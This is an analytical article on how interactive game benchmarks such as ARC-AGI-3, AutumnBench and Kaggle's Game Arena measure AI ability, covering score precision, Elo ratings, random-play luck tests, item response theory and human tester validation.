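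The first Slay the Spire game shows how useful a difficulty setting can be. It gives each player a random map and random card choices, and players can make the game harder in steps. In October 2026 Epoch AI published results from SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the game and its sequel. Frontier models that could barely win a few months earlier won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The easiest setting is therefore nearly saturated, while the hardest still leaves room to separate models. Win rates alone don't show how the models compare with good human players at the same setting.

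Thousands of generated levels may still test only one skill. For example, one shortest-path search program can solve every ordinary maze a generator produces. Any two of these mazes would fail the novelty test that ARC Prize applies to its handmade environments, because a program that solves both need not be longer than a program that solves one.

This matters for the precision of a score. Suppose a benchmark has $G$ different games with $n$ levels each, and its designers want to estimate how well a system would do across all games of a similar kind. The typical error of the average score is

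$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_l^2}{G\,n}}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the amount by which the system's success rate varies from game to game, and $\sigma_l$ is the variation between levels of the same game. More levels per game shrink only the second term. With invented values of 0.3 for $\sigma_g$ and 0.4 for $\sigma_l$, a thousand levels of one game leave an error of about 0.30, or 30 percentage points. One level from each of a hundred games leaves an error of only 0.05, with a tenth of the playing. The thousand levels would give a very precise score for that one game and almost no information about the others.

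### Testing what the system has learned

A game score depends on both what a player has learned about a world and how well the player acts on it. An agent can also score well by memorizing actions that work, without understanding the world. Warrier and colleagues designed AutumnBench to test the learned model of the world more directly. It has 43 small grid worlds, from 3 by 3 cells up to about 25 by 25, with three tasks each, for a total of 129.

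The system first explores a world with no goal and no reward. It can reset the world whenever it likes and decides for itself when to stop. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details. The software then modifies the world and gives the system one of three tasks:

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The system sees a record of play with some areas hidden and has to fill in the hidden part of the last frame.
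- **Change detection.** The world's rules change, and the system has to report the first step at which events differ from what the old rules would have produced.
- **Planning.** The system has to find a series of actions that brings the world into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues write the construction of a test as a function:

$$\tau: (\mathcal{M}, \xi) \mapsto (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

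$\mathcal{M}$ is the world that the system explored, and $\xi$ stands for the details of the question, such as which cells to hide. The function $\tau$ turns them into a test world $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a number of steps $H$. The system learns the general form of $\tau$ before it explores, but the software draws $\xi$ only afterwards. Because the system doesn't know which cells will matter while it explores, it has a reason to learn how the whole world works.

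This is a stricter test than predicting the next frame. For example, in one possible world, every click drops a blue cell that falls until it lands on something, but a red cell at the bottom of the right-hand column destroys anything that touches it. A player who clicks only on the left can soon predict every frame it sees without knowing what the red cell does. If the test hides the bottom of the right-hand column after a blue cell has dropped there, the player will probably fill in a blue cell that no longer exists. Warrier and colleagues call such questions environment-level queries because the answer depends on the whole environment, not on one course of play.

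The score depends only on what the system does in the test world. Test-takers don't have to explain the rules in words or write them as a program, so people and models can take the same test. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier models and found that the people did substantially better. They attributed the gap to differences in how people and models explore and revise their beliefs. The study dates from October 2025, so it does not cover the models that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

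The cause of a failure is easier to find in AutumnBench than in ARC-AGI-3. A system that predicts hidden cells correctly but can't reach a target arrangement has probably learned how the world works but plans badly. If it fails at all three tasks, it probably never learned the rules. However, AutumnBench supplies the goal, so the system doesn't have to set one. Opus 4.7's failure to infer the goal of cd82 could not occur in the same form in AutumnBench.

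The developers wrote the worlds in Autumn, a programming language for describing small grid worlds concisely. This should make it fairly easy to add worlds, such as ones with unusual physics, or other types of question. Any fixed set of tasks still has a maximum score, which a system reaches by answering everything perfectly.

*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes adapting games made for people, which would provide a larger, open-ended supply of tasks. Human games cover more kinds of challenge than one team is likely to invent, and adapting them can make old walkthroughs useless. But models may still recognize a familiar type of game after its details have changed, which would again give an advantage to those trained on text about similar games.

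### Play against other systems

All these tests have a best possible score, but a contest between AI systems gets harder as the systems improve, because the difficulty comes from the opponent. The main example is Game Arena, which Google's competition platform Kaggle launched in 2025 with chess. The first eight models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that the models received the game only as text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal.

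OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament, but a short tournament is a poor measure of skill because one unlucky game can eliminate a strong player. The ranking came from a separate series in which every model played every other model many times. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organizers later told Chessdom's readers there were more than 40. Eight models form 28 pairs, so even 40 matches per pair make 1,120 games.

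Chess players have long used Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to turn such results into a single number per player. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5 on average. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game, player A's rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is A's actual score, $E_A$ is A's expected score and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. If $K$ is 20 and a player rated 1,600 beats one rated 1,800, the winner gains about 15 points and the loser drops by the same amount.

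A small lead is more reliable when it comes from more matches. Between two equally strong players who never draw, chance typically moves the result of 40 games about 8 percentage points away from 50%, a gap of about 55 Elo points. With 100 games, the typical gap is about 35 points. A ranking can reduce this error by combining results against many opponents.

Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, because a player who beats the current leader can always rise above them. But the game itself may impose a limit. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so neither can rise above the other by improving.

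The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. Ratings therefore have no absolute meaning, and if all the models in a group improved at the same rate, their ratings could stay the same. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists two chess leaderboards in April 2026 with different leaders, one at 1,810 points among 214 models and the other at 1,869 among 265. A 59-point lead would mean an expected score of about 58% on a single leaderboard, but it may mean nothing across two unless both fix their scales using the same players. Organizers can do this by including opponents of known strength, such as chess programs with fixed settings or people with official ratings.

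A single number also can't represent three players who beat each other in a circle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even result in every match. This is more likely to matter in games that depend on reading other players. Google added two such games, poker and Werewolf, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. In Werewolf, players with secret roles talk and vote to find out who is lying. Its leaderboard uses an "Equilibrium Rating" and also shows the average cost of a game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January 2026. Google, which makes both models and owns Kaggle, says they noticed when a player's votes did not fit that player's claims.

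Making a game competitive does little to make its rules unfamiliar. Models have read many chess books and recorded games, for example. The opponent is new, though, and a player may have to work out its habits during the match. LLM Skirmish tests this kind of adaptation by having models write programs that fight each other in a five-round tournament. The models can change their programs after seeing the results of each round.

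Five models produced 25 programs each, for a total of 125. The organizers treated every program as a separate player and simulated all 7,750 possible pairings. Four of the five models clearly improved their win rates over the rounds. Because the early programs remain in the comparison, a model's progress can be visible even when its rivals also improve, whereas an ordinary ranking of the models might hide it. The win rates depend on which programs are in the pool, and because the pool has no human players, they don't measure how close the models are to human skill.

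## How difficulty is set and luck is screened out

The environments in ARC-AGI-3 stay the same, unlike an opponent in a contest, who can improve along with the player. ARC Prize therefore had to decide in advance what should make the environments hard, and make sure that players could not get through them by luck.

### Rules that combine

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper relies on combining ideas from earlier levels to make games harder. It rejects the two easiest methods, which are making a game bigger and hiding things from the player.

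In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe how this worked in the 2025 version of ls20. In the first level, the player moves around and uses an object that changes the symbol's shape. The second level adds pellets that refill the supply of steps, and the third makes colour matter too. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the map. Most of these additions are simple on their own, but the player has to find one route that gets the shape and colour right before the steps run out.

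Each new rule multiplies the number of situations that can arise. Suppose a map has 100 positions and the symbol has 4 possible shapes, which makes 400 situations. Adding 4 rotations makes 1,600, adding 4 colours makes 6,400, and adding a counter with 30 values makes 192,000. Doubling the size of the map instead would only have raised the original 400 to 800. A player who understands the rules has only a few more things to do, but a player who searches blindly may have to go through a large share of the 192,000 situations. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that searches this way. It typically took 124 moves to finish the first level of ls20 and about 3,200 to finish the second, and it never finished the third.

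ARC-AGI-2 used the same multiplication in static puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning. With 100 basic operations to choose from, a program can quickly try all 10,000 two-step combinations, but there are 10 billion five-step combinations. ARC-AGI-2 therefore used puzzles that need more steps.

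However, the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 environment build on one another, unlike ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are independent. A misunderstanding that is harmless in one level can therefore make a model fail the next, as happened to Opus 4.7 in the ka59 environment.

### Tests with random play

If random play can finish a level, finishing it is little evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize therefore runs automatic players that choose actions at random. In a first run of up to 50,000 steps, they must not beat any level. This catches gross mistakes, such as a level that ends after almost any key press. In a second run of up to 1,000,000 steps, they must not beat any level after the first. ARC Prize uses a third run, also of 1,000,000 steps, to check all levels for crashes, faulty frames and other errors that only unusual sequences of actions trigger.

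A run of a million steps contains far fewer attempts than steps, because each attempt at a level takes many steps. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts. If random play wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of never winning that level during the run.

Random play also can't distinguish a very hard level from an impossible one. Developers therefore supply recordings of games they won and lost, and the software replays them to check that the same actions still produce the same results. A recorded win proves that a winning sequence exists, though only tests with newcomers can show whether people would find it. The recordings also help developers notice when a later change has broken an environment.

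### From a graph to a probability

To measure luck more precisely, ARC Prize's software maps a level as a graph. It starts from the opening state, tries the available actions, records the state each one leads to, and continues from there. When two routes lead to the same state, the software merges them. A state includes hidden information as well as the picture, because identical pictures can lead to different outcomes. The software stops when it has explored everything or reached a limit on steps, time or graph size.

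If the graph is complete, the chance that random play wins can be worked out backwards from the end. Let $P_t(s)$ be the chance of winning from state $s$ with $t$ moves left. A winning state has a chance of 1, and any other state with no moves left has a chance of 0. For all the rest,

$$P_t(s) = \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{a} P_{t-1}(s_a)$$

where $n_s$ is the number of available actions and $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The formula simply averages over the actions, because a random player is equally likely to choose any of them.

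Suppose a level is a row of three cells. The player starts in the left cell and has three moves to reach the right cell. Each move is left or right with equal probability, and moving left from the left cell has no effect. With one move remaining, the chance of winning is 1/2 from the middle cell and 0 from the left cell. With two moves remaining, it is 1/2 from the middle and 1/4 from the left. At the start, the chance is therefore the average of 1/4 and 1/2, or 3/8.

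Some graphs are too large to complete, but a partial graph still gives bounds on the chance that random play wins. Suppose random play has a 1 in 50,000 chance of winning inside the explored part and a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaving it. Its total chance of winning is then between 1 in 50,000, if it always loses after leaving, and about 1 in 14,000, if it always wins.

ARC Prize's limit is 1 in 10,000, so this invented level would pass. Random play wins the first level of ls20 exactly 1 time in 355, about 28 times the limit. ARC Prize accepts this in an introductory level, where newcomers have to reach the goal fairly soon without knowing what it is. Making the goal easy to reach in this way also makes it easier to reach by chance.

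The paper does not explain how such a level passes the 50,000-step run, in which random play is supposed to beat no level. At 100 steps per attempt, the run contains 500 attempts, which would give random play a 76% chance of winning the first level of ls20 at least once.

The limit applies to a single attempt, and a program can make many. If a level is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one win in 1,000 attempts is

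$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. After 10,000 attempts it is 63%. For the first level of ls20, 1,000 attempts give a 94% chance.

Levels also make it easier to win by luck, because a player who loses can restart the current level without repeating the earlier ones. If an environment has five levels that are all exactly at the limit, the chance of winning all five on the first try is 1 in 10²⁰, but a player who keeps retrying needs only 50,000 attempts on average. The limit therefore can't stop a program with unlimited moves from winning by chance, which is one reason the score penalizes wasted actions.

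### What search achieved in the 2025 preview

The random player in these tests learns nothing from its moves. A competition in July and August 2025 showed how much even a little learning helps. Developers could work with three public games for 30 days, and the final ranking depended on three private ones. ARC Prize received 12 entries and tested 8 of them on the private games. These were the main results:

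| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph search with a learned ranking of actions | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph search without learning | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by fixed rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
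| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model that watches video | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |

Blind Squirrel took second place even though Fluxonian had a higher score. According to Rudakov and colleagues, entries were ranked by the number of levels finished, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker. The percentage scores compare each entry's actions with preliminary human results, so an entry could score well by finishing a few levels efficiently.

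StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, used a small four-layer neural network. The network learned during play which actions were likely to change the picture, and the program chose those more often. It had no information about the goal.

An invented level shows why this was enough to win. The level has 8 buttons of 16 cells each, and the player has three clicks to press three particular buttons in order. A random click on the 4,096 cells hits a given button 1 time in 256, so random play wins about 1 time in 17 million. A player who has learned only where the buttons are wins 1 time in 512. The level would easily meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the calculation counted clicks on every cell, but a program like StochasticGoose would have little trouble with it.

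Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, built a graph of the states it had seen and dropped actions that changed nothing or led in a circle. Whenever it made progress, it labelled the earlier states by their distance from that success and trained a small network to prefer actions that led towards the next success.

The program by Rudakov and colleagues, entered as Explore It Till You Solve It, is the best evidence of what search can do alone, because it had no training. It divides each frame into areas of a single colour and picks out those that look like buttons. It records every state and every action it has tried, and takes the shortest known route to an untried action. This worked because the games were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result.

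A bug made the official entry reset games repeatedly. In the developers' own reruns of up to eight hours, the corrected program typically finished 16 private levels instead of 12. In every run, it finished all nine levels of one private game, as66, without forming any hypotheses about the rules. The median move counts for those nine levels add up to roughly 9,000.

Random play finished six private levels when Rudakov and colleagues allowed it 4,000 moves per game. At most three of these could have been first levels, so luck was enough to finish at least three later ones. The language model in Fluxonian finished five private levels.

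ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". The final rule that later levels must withstand a million random steps deals with the crudest cases. However, the published tests use only a random player that learns nothing, so a level can pass and still be open to a better search. To defend against such a search, the designers rely on combined rules and the penalty for wasted actions. The reruns support the use of combined rules in some games but not in others. The program never got past the third level of ft09 or the second level of ls20, despite having many thousands of moves.

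By June 2026, search programs no longer led. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize of the 2026 competition to The Duck, another entry from Tufa Labs, in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python code. The entries in second and third place also used language models. Like the search programs, the runner-up favoured small shapes in rare colours when exploring, and it stopped clicking on a type of object that had never reacted. Language models had improved and the scoring now rewarded efficiency, so the change doesn't prove that search works poorly in the new environments.

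### Why scores can rise suddenly

The difficulty of the tasks also affects how a benchmark's score grows as models improve. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, describes this relationship. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each task is, and places both on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker solves a task is

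$$p = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. The number $c$ is the chance of success by luck alone. The number $a$, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance rises around the point where ability equals difficulty. As *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains, when $a$ is high, a small change in ability can change the result a great deal.

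*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) gives an example with $a = 1.5$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 14% chance of solving the task, most of it luck. The chance rises to 55% at an ability of 3 and 96% at an ability of 5. The limit on random play in ARC-AGI-3 keeps $c$ at or below 0.0001 for one attempt at a later level. At that limit, 1,000 attempts would raise $c$ to 0.095, close to the 0.1 in the example.

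The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets $c$ to 0 and $a$ to 1. *CWE-bench* (2026), a computer security benchmark for AI agents, applied it to 250 tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chances of success for three tiers of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%. By the formula, their abilities were 1.2 above, 0.4 above and 0.3 below the task's difficulty. Another 66 tasks were so hard that even the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance of solving them. A somewhat better agent would probably solve a few more of these, so scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

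A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard behaves differently. The next table uses the Rasch model to compare two invented benchmarks with the same average difficulty:

| Model's ability | Score if every task has difficulty 5 | Score if difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 88% | 70% |
| 9 | 98% | 87% |

If ability rises from 3 to 7, the score rises by 76 points on the uniform benchmark and by 40 points on the varied one. On the uniform benchmark, a model becomes able to solve nearly all the tasks at about the same time.

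*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks, with one number per benchmark that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-1, the paper's data include only the overall score, so they don't show how difficulty varies from puzzle to puzzle. Similar difficulty among puzzles is therefore an inferred explanation for the sudden rises in scores on the ARC-AGI tests.

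The way ARC Prize selects environments gives some reason to believe it. The random-play tests remove levels that are too easy, and the requirement that people can solve every environment removes those that are too hard, which should narrow the range of difficulty, at least for people. Chollet and colleagues also report that they normalized the distribution of difficulty in ARC-AGI-2, although this may mean only that they made its separate sets of puzzles equally hard. Difficulty varied more in ARC-AGI-1. According to the survey, over 90% of systems solved its simplest kind of puzzle, while success rates on multi-step puzzles were below 10%.

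The order of the levels could also cause jumps. A player who can't finish the second level gets nothing for the later ones, even if they are no harder, so one missing idea can lower the score for a whole environment. OpenAI reports that no frontier model got past the first level of cd82 in the official setup, but that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six after OpenAI changed how the software handled the model's memory. Item response theory usually treats tasks as separate, so it doesn't capture the effect of level order.

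Another problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this as a standard assumption of the theory. The assumption can work well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a statistical model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task assigned a higher probability of success to the successful attempt than to the failed one in 93.7% of comparisons. But this figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because it comes from results of the kind used to fit the model.

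A new model can also improve much more on some kinds of tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, compared with the previous record of 7.8%. On Witness, a private test that also uses interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar tasks could explain this difference. If so, part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 would not reflect improved general ability.

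A sudden rise in score need not mean a sudden rise in ability either. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. The score rose by about 30 points twice, first to 30.2% and then to 62.7%. If all tasks were equally hard, the Rasch model would put the first rise at about 4.5 units of ability and the second at only 1.4. These estimates are very rough because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not the share of tasks solved.

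Near 0%, the curve is almost flat, so a large gain in ability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues warn that this makes the difficulty of new benchmarks hard to estimate, and that their method probably overestimates it when few models have done well. The scores below 1% in March 2026 were therefore weak evidence of how soon models would succeed.

Results from people can help estimate difficulty because they are available before any model succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the time people need for each task as a stand-in for its difficulty, and predicts from it how well AI systems will do. This reverses the usual procedure of item response theory, which estimates difficulty from the test results.

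## How human testers validate the tasks

Random play and search programs can show that a level is not too easy, but ARC Prize needed people who had never seen the level to find out whether it was too hard. Members of the public played each ARC-AGI-3 environment before it could enter the benchmark. ARC Prize also uses their results as the human baseline, comparing the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with the number people took.

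### The sessions in San Francisco

ARC Prize held small sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays at a testing centre in San Francisco. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, each session lasted 90 minutes, and each participant worked through a series of candidate environments. Participants saw a prompt to finish after 20 minutes on one environment and had to stop after 30.

Each player could attempt an environment only once, because someone who plays it again can repeat a known solution. Players could restart their current level but could not return to one they had finished.

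ARC Prize also tried to give people and models the same information. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, its post releasing the human data, says that both received the same short prompt and a list of the available actions, and that neither was told this was an ARC test. However, people saw a picture while models received a grid of numbers, and people had no scratch pad. People also played nine environments in a session, so an environment came after four others on average, and most players already knew what such games were like.

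Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 and another $5 for each environment they finished. A few rushed, abandoning difficult environments to try more of the easy ones. ARC Prize thought they had misunderstood the bonus and excluded their sessions from the analysis.

In total, the paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts, which took 428 hours. The later post gives 458 participants, 28 fewer, without explaining the difference. The post may leave out people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded, but this is a guess.

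The number of attempts is also lower than expected. ARC Prize says participants got through about nine environments per session, but 2,893 attempts by 486 people is only about six each. The paper counts a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, so the missing plays may be mostly ones that people abandoned almost at once, along with those from the excluded sessions. If so, the published success rates are higher than they would be if they included everyone who started an environment.

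ARC Prize believes its study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark. This is doubtful by number of participants, since AutumnBench's developers tested 517 people.

### Two finishers out of ten

About ten people tried each environment. An environment entered the benchmark only if at least two of them independently finished every level. The paper gives the number of testers as exactly ten, but in the released data it ranges from 10 to 15 for every public environment except lp85, which had 54 plays.

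When an environment failed, the team first looked at the share of players who completed each level. If many players stopped at the same level, its rules were probably unclear or it was harder than intended. The team then watched replays to see where players got stuck. A revised environment needed new testers because the previous ones had already seen it. Sessions ran three times a week, so developers did not have to wait long for new testers, whereas two or three months passed between rounds of testing during the work on ARC-AGI-2.

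ARC Prize ended up with 135 environments, about a third as many as it had tested. In its paper, ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the others were too hard for people, or whether it counted a revised version as a new candidate.

Ten people are enough to show that an environment can be solved but too few to measure how hard it is. Suppose a share $p$ of the public could finish a certain environment. The chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is

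$$P(\text{admitted}) = 1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody finishes and that exactly one person does. If half the public could finish the environment, it would almost certainly pass, with a probability of 99%. At 30% the probability is 85%. But an environment that only one person in ten could finish would still pass 26% of the time. If it failed and the revision didn't make it any easier, a second panel would raise its overall chance to 46%.

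Some of the benchmark's environments are therefore probably harder than their test results suggest, because a good panel happened to test them. A new panel would probably do a little worse on them.

The results for a single environment are also imprecise. Two of 14 players (14%) finished bp35, but a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 43%. All 10 players finished r11l, where the interval runs from 69% to 100%.

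### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people finished each one. The figure is not any one person's score, since nobody could have played all 135 in a 90-minute session. Most people who tried a public environment did not finish it.

The released data cover the 25 public environments. In 342 plays, people finished every level 145 times, or 42%. If each environment counts equally, so that lp85 with its 54 plays doesn't dominate, the average is 45%. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the players finished. Here are some examples:

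| Environment | Levels | Players | Finished every level | The other players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 (100%) | None |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 (73%) | Completed two levels at most |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 (46%) | Completed five levels at most |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 (36%) | Four stopped at the last level |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 (30%) | Three did not complete the first level |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 (17%) | Completed five levels at most |
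| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 (14%) | Eight completed six to eight levels |

The last column shows that people failed in different ways. In cd82, everyone who completed a third level went on to finish the environment, so the hard part was understanding the game at all. In lf52 and bp35, most players understood much of the game but stopped near the end. In ka59, three of ten people could not complete the first level, which fits poorly with the design because that level is supposed to replace the instructions.

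However, finishing an environment is a strict standard. A player with a 90% chance of completing each level would finish seven levels in a row only 48% of the time, so the finishing rate can be low even when people do well on most levels.

The 100% figure is easy to misread. ARC Prize's web page for that environment, *Task sp80*, lists "Humans" at 100% in a table of model scores, although only 2 of the 12 testers finished it. Push to Talk wrote that "Humans ace it easily".

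ARC Prize defends the wording by pointing to how it chose the testers. At least two people, and typically five or more, finished each environment "out of a small uncontrolled panel" of about ten members of the public. (The same post calls the study "controlled", which seems to refer to the testing conditions, not to the choice of people.) In the public set, 16 of the 25 environments were finished by five or more people. If two out of ten people with no special preparation can finish an environment, it can't require rare talent or training, and it is solvable even if the other eight fail.

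This reasoning is enough for the argument ARC Prize wanted to make in March 2026. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the benchmark rests on the falsifiable claim that we do not have artificial general intelligence as long as people can do these problems and AI cannot. That argument only requires that some ordinary people can do each problem.

The figures "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The first is the share of environments that at least two people finished. The second is one model's average score, which also drops when the model wastes actions. A comparable figure for AI would be the share of environments that at least two of about ten models finished. LessWrong forum user momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a striking result. That charge is too strong,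 because ARC Prize published its validation rule and the rule depends only on how people did.

### The score of an average tester

The other way to make the comparison fair is to score people the same way as models. OpenAI did this with the published records of play and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. It did not show the calculation, and it had an interest in the result because it was arguing that the official test setup understated its model's ability. momom2 had earlier estimated a range of 40% to 80% by reading values off ARC Prize's graphs with the help of an AI model.

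The released data make an average score of 48% plausible. Players who complete only some levels get partial credit, with later levels counting more, and players lose credit for extra actions. Five public environments had exactly ten players, so the table shows how far each of them got. In these five, 56% of players finished. If they had all matched the human baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 67%. Extra actions would lower that average. Across all 25 environments, partial credit and deductions for extra actions could easily turn a finishing rate of 42% to 45% into an average score of 48%.

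This estimate applies only to the public environments. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the private ones are significantly harder for both people and AI. The average tester therefore probably scored lower on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to rank frontier models. ARC Prize has released the records of play only for the public set, so outsiders can't check how much lower. Comparing the 48% with a model's official score probably overstates how well people do relative to the model, because the two scores come from different environments.

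This did not change the main result in March 2026, since 48% is also far above 1%. It matters more for models that score between about 40% and 100%, which may outperform the average tester while scoring well below the 100% that ARC Prize lists for humans.

### Testing for the earlier puzzles

The human figures for the earlier ARC tests measure different things. For ARC-AGI-1, the scores of 97% and 98% on the whole private set came from only two people. Outside researchers later ran larger studies on the public puzzles. One of them, *H-ARC* (2024), separates the average person's accuracy from the share of puzzles that at least one participant solved, which a single figure of 100% does not do.

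For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in 515 sessions and introduced the rule of two solvers. As with ARC-AGI-3, sessions lasted 90 minutes, and testers were paid a similar amount, $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report 13,405 attempts, of which 62% succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, compared with 7.4 minutes for an ARC-AGI-3 environment.

The rule was looser for the puzzles than it is for ARC-AGI-3 environments. An environment passes only if two people finish all of it. A puzzle passed if two people each solved at least one of its test grids in two tries, and about a third of the puzzles had more than one grid.

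The ARC-AGI-2 team also used the human results to divide the puzzles so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private test sets differed by no more than one percentage point. Average human accuracy on the public test puzzles is therefore a fair guide to accuracy on the hidden ones. This is not true of ARC-AGI-3, whose designers deliberately made the public environments easier.

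### Who the testers were and how hard they tried

ARC Prize did not select testers for puzzle-solving ability, and they varied in age, education, income and occupation. But they all lived near San Francisco, could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre on a weekday, and wanted to. ARC Prize did not try to make the group representative, so the testers' results can't give a precise average for the general population.

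The testers' motivation is a more serious problem. Someone who tried nine environments and finished 42% of them would have earned a bonus of about $19 on top of a fee of about $130. The bonus was also the same for easy and hard environments, so a player who was stuck could usually expect to earn more by moving on. The people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded did this to an extreme, but others may have done it to a lesser degree.

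Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, so many people stopped before a typical successful player would have finished. Some of them would probably have succeeded if they had kept going, which means the finishing rates measure persistence as well as ability.

Excluding low-effort sessions has the opposite effect, because it removes failures. Calculating the result in more than one way can show how much such choices matter. *H-ARC* did this for participants who dropped out, filling in their missing answers to get a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate. ARC Prize gives only one set of figures and doesn't say how many sessions it excluded.

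Experience with video games could also have helped some testers. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, neither occupation nor experience with technology, programming, mathematics or puzzles was clearly related to performance, but those puzzles were static. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes its participants but doesn't compare the results of gamers and non-gamers.

In an independent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid 64 people from the online recruitment platform Prolific to play public ARC-AGI-3 games while saying their thoughts aloud. The researchers recorded the players' speech and every action, and analysed 144 completed games.

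In 37 of these, or about a quarter, players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object behaved differently. Players' familiarity with games gave them ideas to test, some of which were wrong. Players recognized a rule before it first took effect in only 4% of the cases where the researchers could date both events.

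The recordings also show that even successful players were often confused. On 79 occasions, a player said they did not understand a rule and could not offer an explanation, and on 57 occasions a player did not know the goal of the level. In one lf52 game, a player clicked repeatedly to try to move objects along a track before discovering that the arrow keys moved them. About 41% of the actions players took to gather information were exploration without a particular hypothesis. This kind of play uses actions, so the human baseline includes it.

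The study supports the claim that people can solve the public environments, because it includes completed games for all 25 from a different group of people. It can't show what share of people would succeed, because Liu and colleagues admitted only people who could beat a practice game within 10 minutes, gave them up to an hour for each real game, and analysed only completed games. The games were already public, so it is harder to be sure that every player was new to them.

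### A baseline from those who finished

ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

For example, suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40, the third-best result, and the six who failed don't affect it. If they were ranked below everyone who succeeded, the median person would be someone who failed, so there would be no baseline. When ARC Prize compares GPT-6 Astra with "the median tested human", it therefore means the median among people who completed the level.

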